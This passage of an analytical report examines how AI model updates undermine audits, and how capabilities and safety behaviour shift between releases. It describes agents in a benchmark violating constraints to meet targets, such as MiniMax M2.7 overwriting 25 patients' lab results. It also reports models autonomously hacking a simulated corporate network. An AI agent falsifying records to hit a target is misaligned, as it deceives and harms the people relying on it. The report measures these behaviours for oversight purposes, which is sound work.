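| | The user organisation controls changes | The provider controls changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in one model | The audit holds until the organisation changes the model | The fault may disappear, or a new one appear, without the organisation knowing |
| Bias shared by many models | The audit holds, and a new model will probably have the bias too | The bias probably remains, but its measured size may be wrong |

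Facchini tested only the case of a shared bias in models that a provider controls. The theory took its present form after the first two rounds, so their results are not an independent test of it. Facchini fixed one prediction before collecting the October data, that the premium would be positive for every model and start-up. It held in most cases, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed no premium for the energy start-up, so the prediction as stated failed.

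GPT-5.6 Sol's results also suggest that a shared bias can weaken in some models. All the evidence comes from one kind of task, so a bias in hiring or medical advice might persist less reliably. An investment fund can use the finding to decide what to look for in its next model, but not to predict how large the effect will be.

### How much notice providers give

A company can repeat an audit in time only if it knows a change is coming. Facchini examined the public documentation and contracts of the five providers and Together AI as they stood on 29 October 2026.

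| Provider | Minimum notice for generally available models | Notice in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants | 3 months for GPT-4.1, which shuts down on 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still active |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | Only the removal date is known for DeepSeek V3.1 |
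| Google | None | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

The stated minimum notice ranges from none to six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral each gave about half the notice their policies describe. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for the short notice it gave for GPT-4.1.

None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. Anthropic's 60 days, for example, appear in documentation it can edit, not in its commercial terms. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately. Facchini was also the only person to classify the documents, with help from a language model, so a second reader might have interpreted some passages differently.

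A company only needs enough notice of a model's retirement to test the successor before switching. Three months should be enough for a test that Facchini ran on six models in a day. Facchini points out that no notice period lasts as long as the year for which New York accepts an audit, but it doesn't need to. The more serious gap is that notice of retirement does not cover version drift.

If an auditor finished testing a hiring tool built on GPT-4.1 on 14 September 2026, the employer could cite the audit under a one-year rule until September 2027, eight months after the model's shutdown. By then the vendor would have had to replace the model in the tool. The city's rule does not specify whether the updated tool would still count as the same tool, and the published audit need not mention the change.

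### Auditing several models in succession

One remedy that Facchini proposes is to audit a property across a provider's successive models instead of in one model. An auditor would:

1. fix the prompts, the outcomes and the calculations, and keep exact copies;
2. test the current model and any predecessors still available, on the same day and then again on others;
3. run the same test on each new release;
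4. publish the range of results along with the latest figure.

Open-weight models make this easier, because the auditor can keep every version. For models on a provider's servers, the auditor has to save the old model's answers, since that model may be unavailable by the time the new one is released.

Such a series would be better at warning of a bias than at ruling one out. If ten models in a row favour elite founders, a fund has good reason to expect the same of the eleventh. But a developer could still introduce a bias in the next release after ten models that treated founders equally, so a regulator should not accept a clean record as a substitute for testing the new model.

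One series could serve everyone who uses those models for the same task, so it would be wasteful for each employer to pay for its own. A public body, an industry association or the vendor could fund it. New York already lets vendors arrange an audit that several employers use, but the employers remain legally responsible for making sure it is done.

### Recording which model answered

A cheaper remedy is for providers to state in every response which version of the model produced it. For this to help, each party has to do something:

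1. The provider returns the name of the model that answered, along with a fingerprint, a code that changes whenever the provider alters how it serves the model.
2. The company that receives the response stores both, with the date and the name it requested.
3. The auditor lists them in the audit report.
4. The company compares new responses with the list and looks into any mismatch.

A model's name alone is not enough to show whether the model has changed. Facchini recorded the names that providers returned in 2026, and they always matched the ones requested, so Claude Fable 5.1's name stayed the same while its elite premium rose. Only a fingerprint could have revealed any change on Anthropic's servers, and only if Anthropic updated the fingerprint honestly. With a reliable fingerprint, Facchini could have distinguished a change by the provider from ordinary variation.

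Providers already know which model they are serving, so the main drawback for them would be having to disclose each change. Employers often buy a hiring tool from a vendor, which calls the provider's model. The vendor can read the model's name in the response, but the employer may see only a candidate's score, so employers would need a contract that obliges the vendor to pass on the record. New York could also help applicants by adding the model version to the details that employers must publish.

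The record should document the test as well as the model. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts only because the 2025 files had survived.

### Repeating the audit when the model changes

The third remedy is to end reliance on an audit when the model changes, instead of on a fixed date. How to choose such triggers in general is a separate question, but for a known change of model the procedure is simple:

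1. The provider announces a retirement or redirect, or the company notices a new fingerprint.
2. The company runs the original test on the new version while the old one is still available.
3. It runs the old version again on the same day for comparison.
4. It compares every outcome, including the decision as well as the amount, and delays the switch if the results are unacceptable.

A repeat audit can be smaller than the original if the company only needs to detect large changes. With 5,400 requests each time, Facchini could detect a change in the elite premium of about 0.10 in d. With a quarter as many requests, 1,350, the smallest detectable change would double to about 0.20, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Both figures are calculated as if requests were independent. To generalise beyond these founders, an auditor needs more names, not just more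 requests about the same ones.

For changes that nobody announces, a company can run a small test regularly. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, borrows two statistics from software monitoring for this purpose. One of them, the Population Stability Index, compares how often each category of answer appeared in two periods:

PSI = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

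It is zero when the shares have not changed. DeepSeek's older model funded 58.9% of all founders and its successor 73.9%, which gives

(0.739 − 0.589) × ln(0.739 / 0.589) + (0.261 − 0.411) × ln(0.261 / 0.411) ≈ 0.10.

GPT-4.1 funded every founder in both years, so the index for its decisions would be zero, even though its preferences among founders had changed. Its average offer fell by less than 5%. Overall figures can stay almost the same while the differences between groups change, so a company that monitors for bias has to track those differences.

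Repeat audits would cost the most of the three remedies, and the parties that pay for them don't decide how often audits are needed. In New York the employer is responsible for the audit, but the provider chooses when to change the model, and the vendor may choose when to adopt the new one. If 1,000 employers use the same tool and its model changes three times a year, separate audits would total 3,000 a year. Sharing one audit per change would reduce that to three, plus any checks each employer needs for its own applicants.

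It would be fairer if the company that changes the model paid for the shared test. This would also give providers a reason to keep models stable for longer, though they would probably pass some of the cost on in their prices. In Illinois the developer will pay the auditor, and the law forbids making the fee depend on the findings. A similar rule could protect audits of a model's behaviour. Until providers are required to pay, a large employer can try to negotiate for notice of changes, version records and a period when the old and new models are both available, but a small employer may have to rely on the vendor.

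## How much capabilities change between releases

Whether a new model needs new tests depends partly on how much its abilities have changed since the previous model. A single overall score is the most convenient way to track this, but it can hide a large change in one dangerous ability. A capability profile lists a model's scores on separate abilities, such as mathematics, coding and hacking.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 seven weeks apart in the spring of 2026. The overall scores below come from Epoch AI. The hacking results come from the UK AI Security Institute's expert tasks, as gentic.news reported them.

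| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 5 March | 23 April | 49 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 156.5 | 158.7 | +2.2 points |
| Expert hacking tasks solved | 52.4% | 71.4% | +19 percentage points |

GPT-5.5 failed 40% fewer of the hacking tasks than GPT-5.4, and it was only the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks on a corporate network. The gap between the two models' ECI scores is about what the best models normally gain in two months, and the scores' 90% confidence intervals overlap. An overseer who saw only the ECI scores could reasonably have treated GPT-5.5 as a slightly better GPT-5.4. A bank would have needed the hacking score to see that its risk had changed.

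### The average pace

The ECI uses at least four benchmark results for each model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Different models take different benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, with one equation:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Each model gets the value of C that best fits all its results. If a model beats the prediction on one benchmark out of twenty and matches it on the rest, C rises only a little. An ability that none of the benchmarks test has no effect on C.

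The ECI scale has no natural zero, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. Globaia, which charts the index, also notes that Epoch AI refits the scale as new results arrive, which can shift older scores by a few points. An overseer who records an ECI score should therefore include the date, and should compare models using scores from the same version of the scale.

The frontier's average growth of 14 points a year comes from 13 models that each set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. On average, a new record came every 53 days and added 2.2 points, but the gains varied widely. OpenAI's o1 beat o1-mini by 6.0 points, while GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3.

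The latest records are above the trend. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, a score of 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI's trend line had predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the trend. Within days, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Two results like this in one month make it more likely that growth has sped up, but they don't yet establish a new rate.

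METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026, as summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its estimate.

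The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looking at each developer's frontier separately. OpenAI's frontier began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and because OpenAI then held most of the records, the whole industry seemed to accelerate. Anthropic's frontier sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic started training reasoning models on a large scale later. On this account, Anthropic has gone through a single change that OpenAI went through earlier, so there is less reason to expect growth to keep accelerating. Either way, someone who oversees one developer should look at that developer's own releases as well as the industry average.

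### Time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses ability as the length of a task. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and b describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person five hours, however long the model takes.

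METR's newest estimates, from 20 November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks the best models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

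Estimates of individual models' time horizons are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) compares two Claude models that Anthropic released two and a half months apart. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 one of about 12, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is over 12 times the bottom, which equals 13 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. The interval was wide because METR had too few very long tasks and had to guess how long a person would need for many of them. It has since added longer tasks.

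*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human task-completion times matter. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours. But such an error would affect all models alike, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what one model can do.

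The growth rate of time horizons also needs careful interpretation, because equal multiples aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

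### The jump on a simulated company network

Some abilities do not grow steadily. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute has built. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the network's security design had passed a review and that no way in was deliberately planted. The model has to find its own route in and use it without human help.

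| Model | Release | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | Never succeeded |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September, in stages | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By 17 November | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute put the median cost at $168.

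The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a defended company. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger evidence if Sol had the same extra access, because the conditions would then have helped Sol just as much.

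Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. The advice was sensible despite the test's favourable conditions, because attackers may find ways around safeguards and many real networks are less secure than the one in the test.

### What a delay costs

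At the average rates, it is easy to calculate how far the frontier moves while evidence waits for a decision:

growth in ECI points = 14 × months / 12

growth of the time horizon = 2^(months / 3.6)

| Delay | ECI points | Time horizon multiplied by | A real gap of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | 1.8 | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro (3.5 points) |
| 6 months | 7 | 3.2 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.3 Codex (6.2 points) |
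| 12 months | 14 | 10 | o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro (14.7 points) |

If the frontier now moves twice as fast on the ECI, the points double to 7, 14 and 28.

These sums work reasonably well for the whole frontier over a year but are much less reliable for a single developer's next model. The table below compares the growth predicted from the average rate with the change Epoch AI measured. The scores of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 come from November, later than the others, so those two changes could be off by a few points.

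| Older and newer model | Days between releases | Predicted change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | 56 | +2.1 | about +8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash → 3.6 Flash | 63 | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash → 3.7 Flash | 23 | +0.9 | +3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April → August version | 111 | +4.3 | +5.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 → Fable 5.2 | 153 | +5.9 | about +11.5 |

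Google's new Flash model in July brought no measurable change in overall capability, and the one released three weeks later brought more than three times the predicted change. An overseer who assumed steady growth would have worried too much about the first and too little about the second.

The calculation from the average rate fails completely for the ability to break into a network like Zero Energy. Suppose the institute had tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the day of its release and immediately published that it failed. The statement that OpenAI's newest model could not get through the network would have remained true for 56 days, until GPT-6 Astra arrived. A decision based on that statement on day 57 would have been seriously misinformed, even though the average rate implies a gain of only about 2 ECI points over 56 days.

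For such an ability, the main question is whether a new model has come out since the test. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI released a new main model every 56 days on average, with intervals ranging from 28 to 98 days. If someone had tested the newest model on a random day in that period, there would have been about a 53% chance of a successor within 30 days and about a 98% chance within 91 days. Most of those releases brought no jump like the one on Zero Energy, but the average growth rate could not be used to predict which one would.

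### Why an ability can appear suddenly

A sudden success doesn't always mean that the model's underlying skill rose suddenly. An attack on a company network has many steps, and one failure can end it. The institute's earlier simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. If a model had the same chance of completing each step and could never try again, its chance of completing the whole attack would be that figure multiplied by itself 32 times:

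| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

These numbers are only an illustration, because the steps in a real attack differ in difficulty and an AI agent can often retry. But they show how a modest improvement in each step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. The danger to the company is just as real either way, because an attacker benefits only from completing the attack.

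A test that counts partial progress can therefore give earlier warning. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, compared the same two models on 226 hacking challenges of varying difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. An increase of about two and a half times is still a large jump, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score was already well above zero. An overseer who reads that a model failed a long task should ask how many steps it completed and where it got stuck, because a model that fails at the last step poses a very different risk from one that fails at the first.

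### Uneven progress within one company

An average success rate can hide large differences between types of work, even within one field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses records of the company's own staff's work to estimate how often its agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate was 46% in October, compared with 23% in March. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports the coding result as a 75% failure rate.

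The overall figure also depends on which tasks people give the agents. Suppose half the tasks are monitoring and half are serving code. With the October success rates, the agents complete

(0.5 × 79%) + (0.5 × 25%) = 52%.

If staff learn what the agents are good at and raise the share of monitoring to 70%, the overall rate becomes

(0.7 × 79%) + (0.3 × 25%) = 63%.

The agents appear to have improved by 11 points, although their abilities haven't changed. The bias can also hide real improvement, if staff hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents. Without success rates for each type of task in both months, an outsider can't tell how much of the rise from 23% to 46% came from better models.

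Success rates can also include tasks that people helped with. The Rundown AI reported that in OpenAI's earlier data, from September, people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and that the success charts left out uncertain outcomes. A hospital that wants to use an agent unsupervised should therefore look only at how often it succeeds without help.

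Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's figures contradict the time horizons. He used ECI scores to estimate the length of task the models should complete 80% of the time. His estimate was 33 times the length that OpenAI's internal data suggest. For the frontier on 1 September, he estimated 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

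Part of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete as written, which test designers normally remove. Naam raises this objection himself. If 15% of a company's requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam's comparison is still a good reason not to promise a buyer that a model with a one-week horizon can do a week of the buyer's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports that caution. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, including the two at the top of the ECI.

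GPT-6 Astra's capabilities were also uneven. Its hacking scores stood out, but it came last among the models compared on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, a test of expert knowledge, and third on an index of coding agents, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. A buyer who wanted a research assistant and a security team that feared an attack could both have read these results correctly and reached opposite conclusions about how much had changed.

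### Faster falls in pretraining loss

A further measure comes from inside the developers. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the next token)

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss is the average prediction error per token (a word or part of a word), so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

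The change is easier to grasp as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. A fall of 0.022 in the loss lowers perplexity by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 lowers it by about 14%.

The data show that OpenAI's newer models predict its code much better before any further training, but not that the finished models are improving seven times as fast. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, among other things. In that stage, a developer could make a model far better at hacking without changing its pretraining loss.

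Broader measures have not shown the same break. On 5 December METR suggested that differences in how well models use additional output, such as longer reasoning, might explain why the trend broke in OpenAI's loss but not in the ECI or METR's own index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises the suggestion, which METR offers as a hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

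Even the loss may not keep falling at the new rate. In gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the steep line mostly reflects the company catching up and should flatten again. The data cover only 13 models over about four years, and a handful of recent ones determine the slope, so the data are too limited to settle the question.

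The loss is useful to an overseer mainly because a developer can measure it before the model is finished. If it drops sharply, the overseer has good reason to ask what the developer expects the next model to be able to do. Nobody has published a reliable way to predict from that drop how many hacking tasks the model will solve, so measuring the loss can't replace testing the finished model.

### Problems in comparing two models

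A test is saturated when models score so highly that their results no longer show which is better. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. A successor could be far better at exploiting flaws and still score 100% on the old version. The rebuilt version could show the improvement, but only if the tester runs both models on it.

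Differences in test settings or model version can look like progress, or hide it. The ECI pages combine Epoch AI's own runs with results from developers and other outside testers, so two models may have had different tools or amounts of time to reason. Versions with similar names can also have very different scores. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.6, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, and OpenAI released all three within two weeks. The gap between Instant and Pro equals more than 15 months of average growth. An overseer who compares last year's Pro version with this year's Instant version could conclude that the developer's models had got worse.

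Long tests are expensive, so testers often run them only a few times. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for an earlier version of the same model. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance more than a third of the time. The stronger sign of progress was that the newer version also completed an industrial control simulation that no earlier model had passed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. This leaves no doubt that it was far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't show that the model would always succeed.

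Most developers also release too few top models for anyone to estimate their pace precisely. Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 came out 153 days apart, and the 90% interval for Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Even if Fable 5.2's score of 174 were exact, Anthropic's pace between the two could have been anywhere from 20 to 35 ECI points a year. The low end is still faster than the industry's average of 14, but a forecast of Anthropic's next model that used the wrong end of the range would be off by several points within six months.

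## How much safety behaviour changes between releases

Capability scores don't show whether a new model behaves more safely than the one it replaces. A more capable model may follow a hospital's privacy rules more reliably, but it may also complete a harmful task that its predecessor couldn't. It can improve on average but get worse in the few cases that matter most to a particular user. An overseer therefore needs separate measurements of safety behaviour, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, breaks the rules in its instructions or writes code that attackers can exploit.

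An AI agent may avoid causing harm only because it fails at the task. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that write and run code, therefore pairs each of 212 risky tasks with a harmless version of the same work. If an agent can't complete the harmless version, its result on the risky one doesn't count. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, completed 92.0% of the harmless tasks and caused harm in 20.9% of the risky ones that counted. Agents of similar ability differed markedly in how often they caused harm, so ability alone was a poor guide to safety.

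### Rule-breaking in nine product families

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) make the broadest comparison of old and new models in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, whose current version includes models from 2026. They gave agents 40 tasks in which an agent that works honestly may miss its target. In one task, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the patients on file qualify. MiniMax's M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of 25 others so that they appeared to qualify.

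Each task had two wordings, one that required the model to meet the target and one that only stressed the target's importance, so each model had up to 80 runs. A panel of AI models graded the runs, and the table shows the share it judged to be intentional misconduct.

| Product family | Older model | Newer model | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
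| GPT-5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
| MiniMax M2 → M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
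| Gemini 3.0 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

Misconduct fell in five successors and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT exceeded sampling error. The panel also scored how serious each run was, from 0 to 5, and GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro improved on this score by more than sampling error. Across both measures, two families got worse, three got better and four showed no clear change.

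If no model had changed, nine independent comparisons would still produce at least one false alarm about 37% of the time. Grok's increase is large enough that it is unlikely to be a false alarm, but GPT's is less certain. OpenAI released other models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, including GPT-5.4, so the result can't show which release brought GPT's increase.

These rates don't predict how often agents break rules in ordinary use, because the researchers built the tasks around a conflict between a target and a rule. Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero, but the test had only 40 scenarios, so the model could still break rules in nearly 9% of similar ones.

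### Harmful answers across four generations of Gemma

Google's open-weight Gemma models gave harmful responses more often in the third generation and less often in the fourth. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, reports harmful-response rates of 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Each figure averages three runs with different random seeds. With only three runs per model, no difference between two generations could reach statistical significance, however large. Still, every Gemma 3 run had a higher rate than every Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 run.

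Test prompts developed for one model generation seldom worked on another. When Mitra reused prompts across generations, only 1.4% to 7.9% of them drew a harmful response. Prompts developed for Gemma 2 drew harmful responses from Gemma 2 19.0% of the time, but from Gemma 3 less than 7% of the time. An overseer who only reran the old prompts would have concluded that Gemma 3 was much safer, even though Gemma 3 gave harmful responses more often than any other generation when each was tested with prompts developed for it.

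On 400 standard prompts that nobody had adapted to a particular model, the four rates were much lower (5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6%), but Gemma 3 still stood out. Mitra therefore goes too far in concluding that fixed benchmarks would miss the rise in Gemma 3 entirely. Prompts that testers developed against an older model are less trustworthy.

Some behaviour changes less between releases. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance varied less within a model family than between families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, for example, unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%. The paper infers that one model represents its family reasonably well. Testing one model may therefore be enough for choosing between families, but a change too small to affect that choice can still matter to people who already use the model.

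Other families have changed more. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. The ranking of models within a family can also change between generations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in the next generation Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash. A buyer therefore can't assume that the size of model that was safer in one generation will be safer in the next.

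### Security of the code that models write

The security of code written by models is easier to track across releases, because a tester can attack a program and see whether the attack succeeds. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (October 2026), de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues collected 380,800 short programs written by 32 models from seven families, with three successive versions of each family. They tested whether each program worked and whether it withstood an attack.

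In every model family, the newest version wrote more code that worked and was secure than the first version did, but no family stopped writing code that worked and was insecure. Among the newest leading models, working but insecure code ranged from 13% of all programs (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

Comparing only the first and last versions would have hidden some setbacks. The next table shows the change from each family's first version, in percentage points, on a tougher measure, the share of tasks for which 50 attempts produced at least one working program but no secure one.

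| Family | Middle version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +7.4 | −3.3 (not significant) |
| Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) | +4.2 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | +3.6 | No significant change |
| DeepSeek | −11.4 | −16.0 |
| OpenAI | −18.1 | −14.8 |

The middle versions of the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models failed to find any secure solution more often than the versions before them. This setback had disappeared by the newest versions, so comparing only the oldest and newest would have shown an improvement or no clear change. The setbacks also did not appear when each model had only one attempt per task. Qwen's middle version was a specialised coding model without a reasoning mode, which may explain its result better than its release date does.

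New weaknesses also appeared, even though security improved on average. In one kind of task, earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain text search, while the newest ones wrote a more flexible search that lets an attacker supply a pattern designed to exhaust the computer's resources. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smaller model, was less secure than GPT-5 mini in most of the 16 weakness categories that caused the most trouble overall. Several categories include only one or two tasks, so these findings are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how common a weakness is.

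The results also depend on which model families are studied. An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues found the gap between working and secure code narrowing for GPT and Claude but not for the open-weight Llama. De Moura and colleagues found it narrowing in all five open-weight families they studied, so a buyer shouldn't treat open weights as a sign of insecure code.

### Gains and losses on individual cases

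A model's average score can rise while it loses some abilities that people rely on. In this invented example, a hospital gives the same 100 cases to an old model and a new one.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

A hospital might replace an AI model with a newer one that, on 100 cases, corrects ten of the old model's errors but makes six new ones. Accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, but the hospital may still be worse off if one of the new errors is a missed warning about a dangerous combination of drugs. The new errors are 6% of all cases, or 7.5% of the cases the old model got right, so a report has to state which percentage it gives.

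Real updates show the same mixture. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and by more than chance would explain.

| Update | Test | Change in average accuracy | Questions better | Questions worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
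| | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had room to change, so an easier workload might show fewer changes. The measured change also depends on the marking rules. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.9-point fall in following instructions shrinks to 0.04 points if the marker tolerates small differences in format. A person reading the answers might never notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

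One run per question is not enough to find these changes. When Xu and Wu picked a single run of each model at random, only 87 of 202 reliable losses showed up, and only half of the 175 apparent losses were reliable. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a similar result for an update of a small Llama model. A single run missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes it flagged were noise. Three runs per question would have been enough to make the scores fairly consistent.

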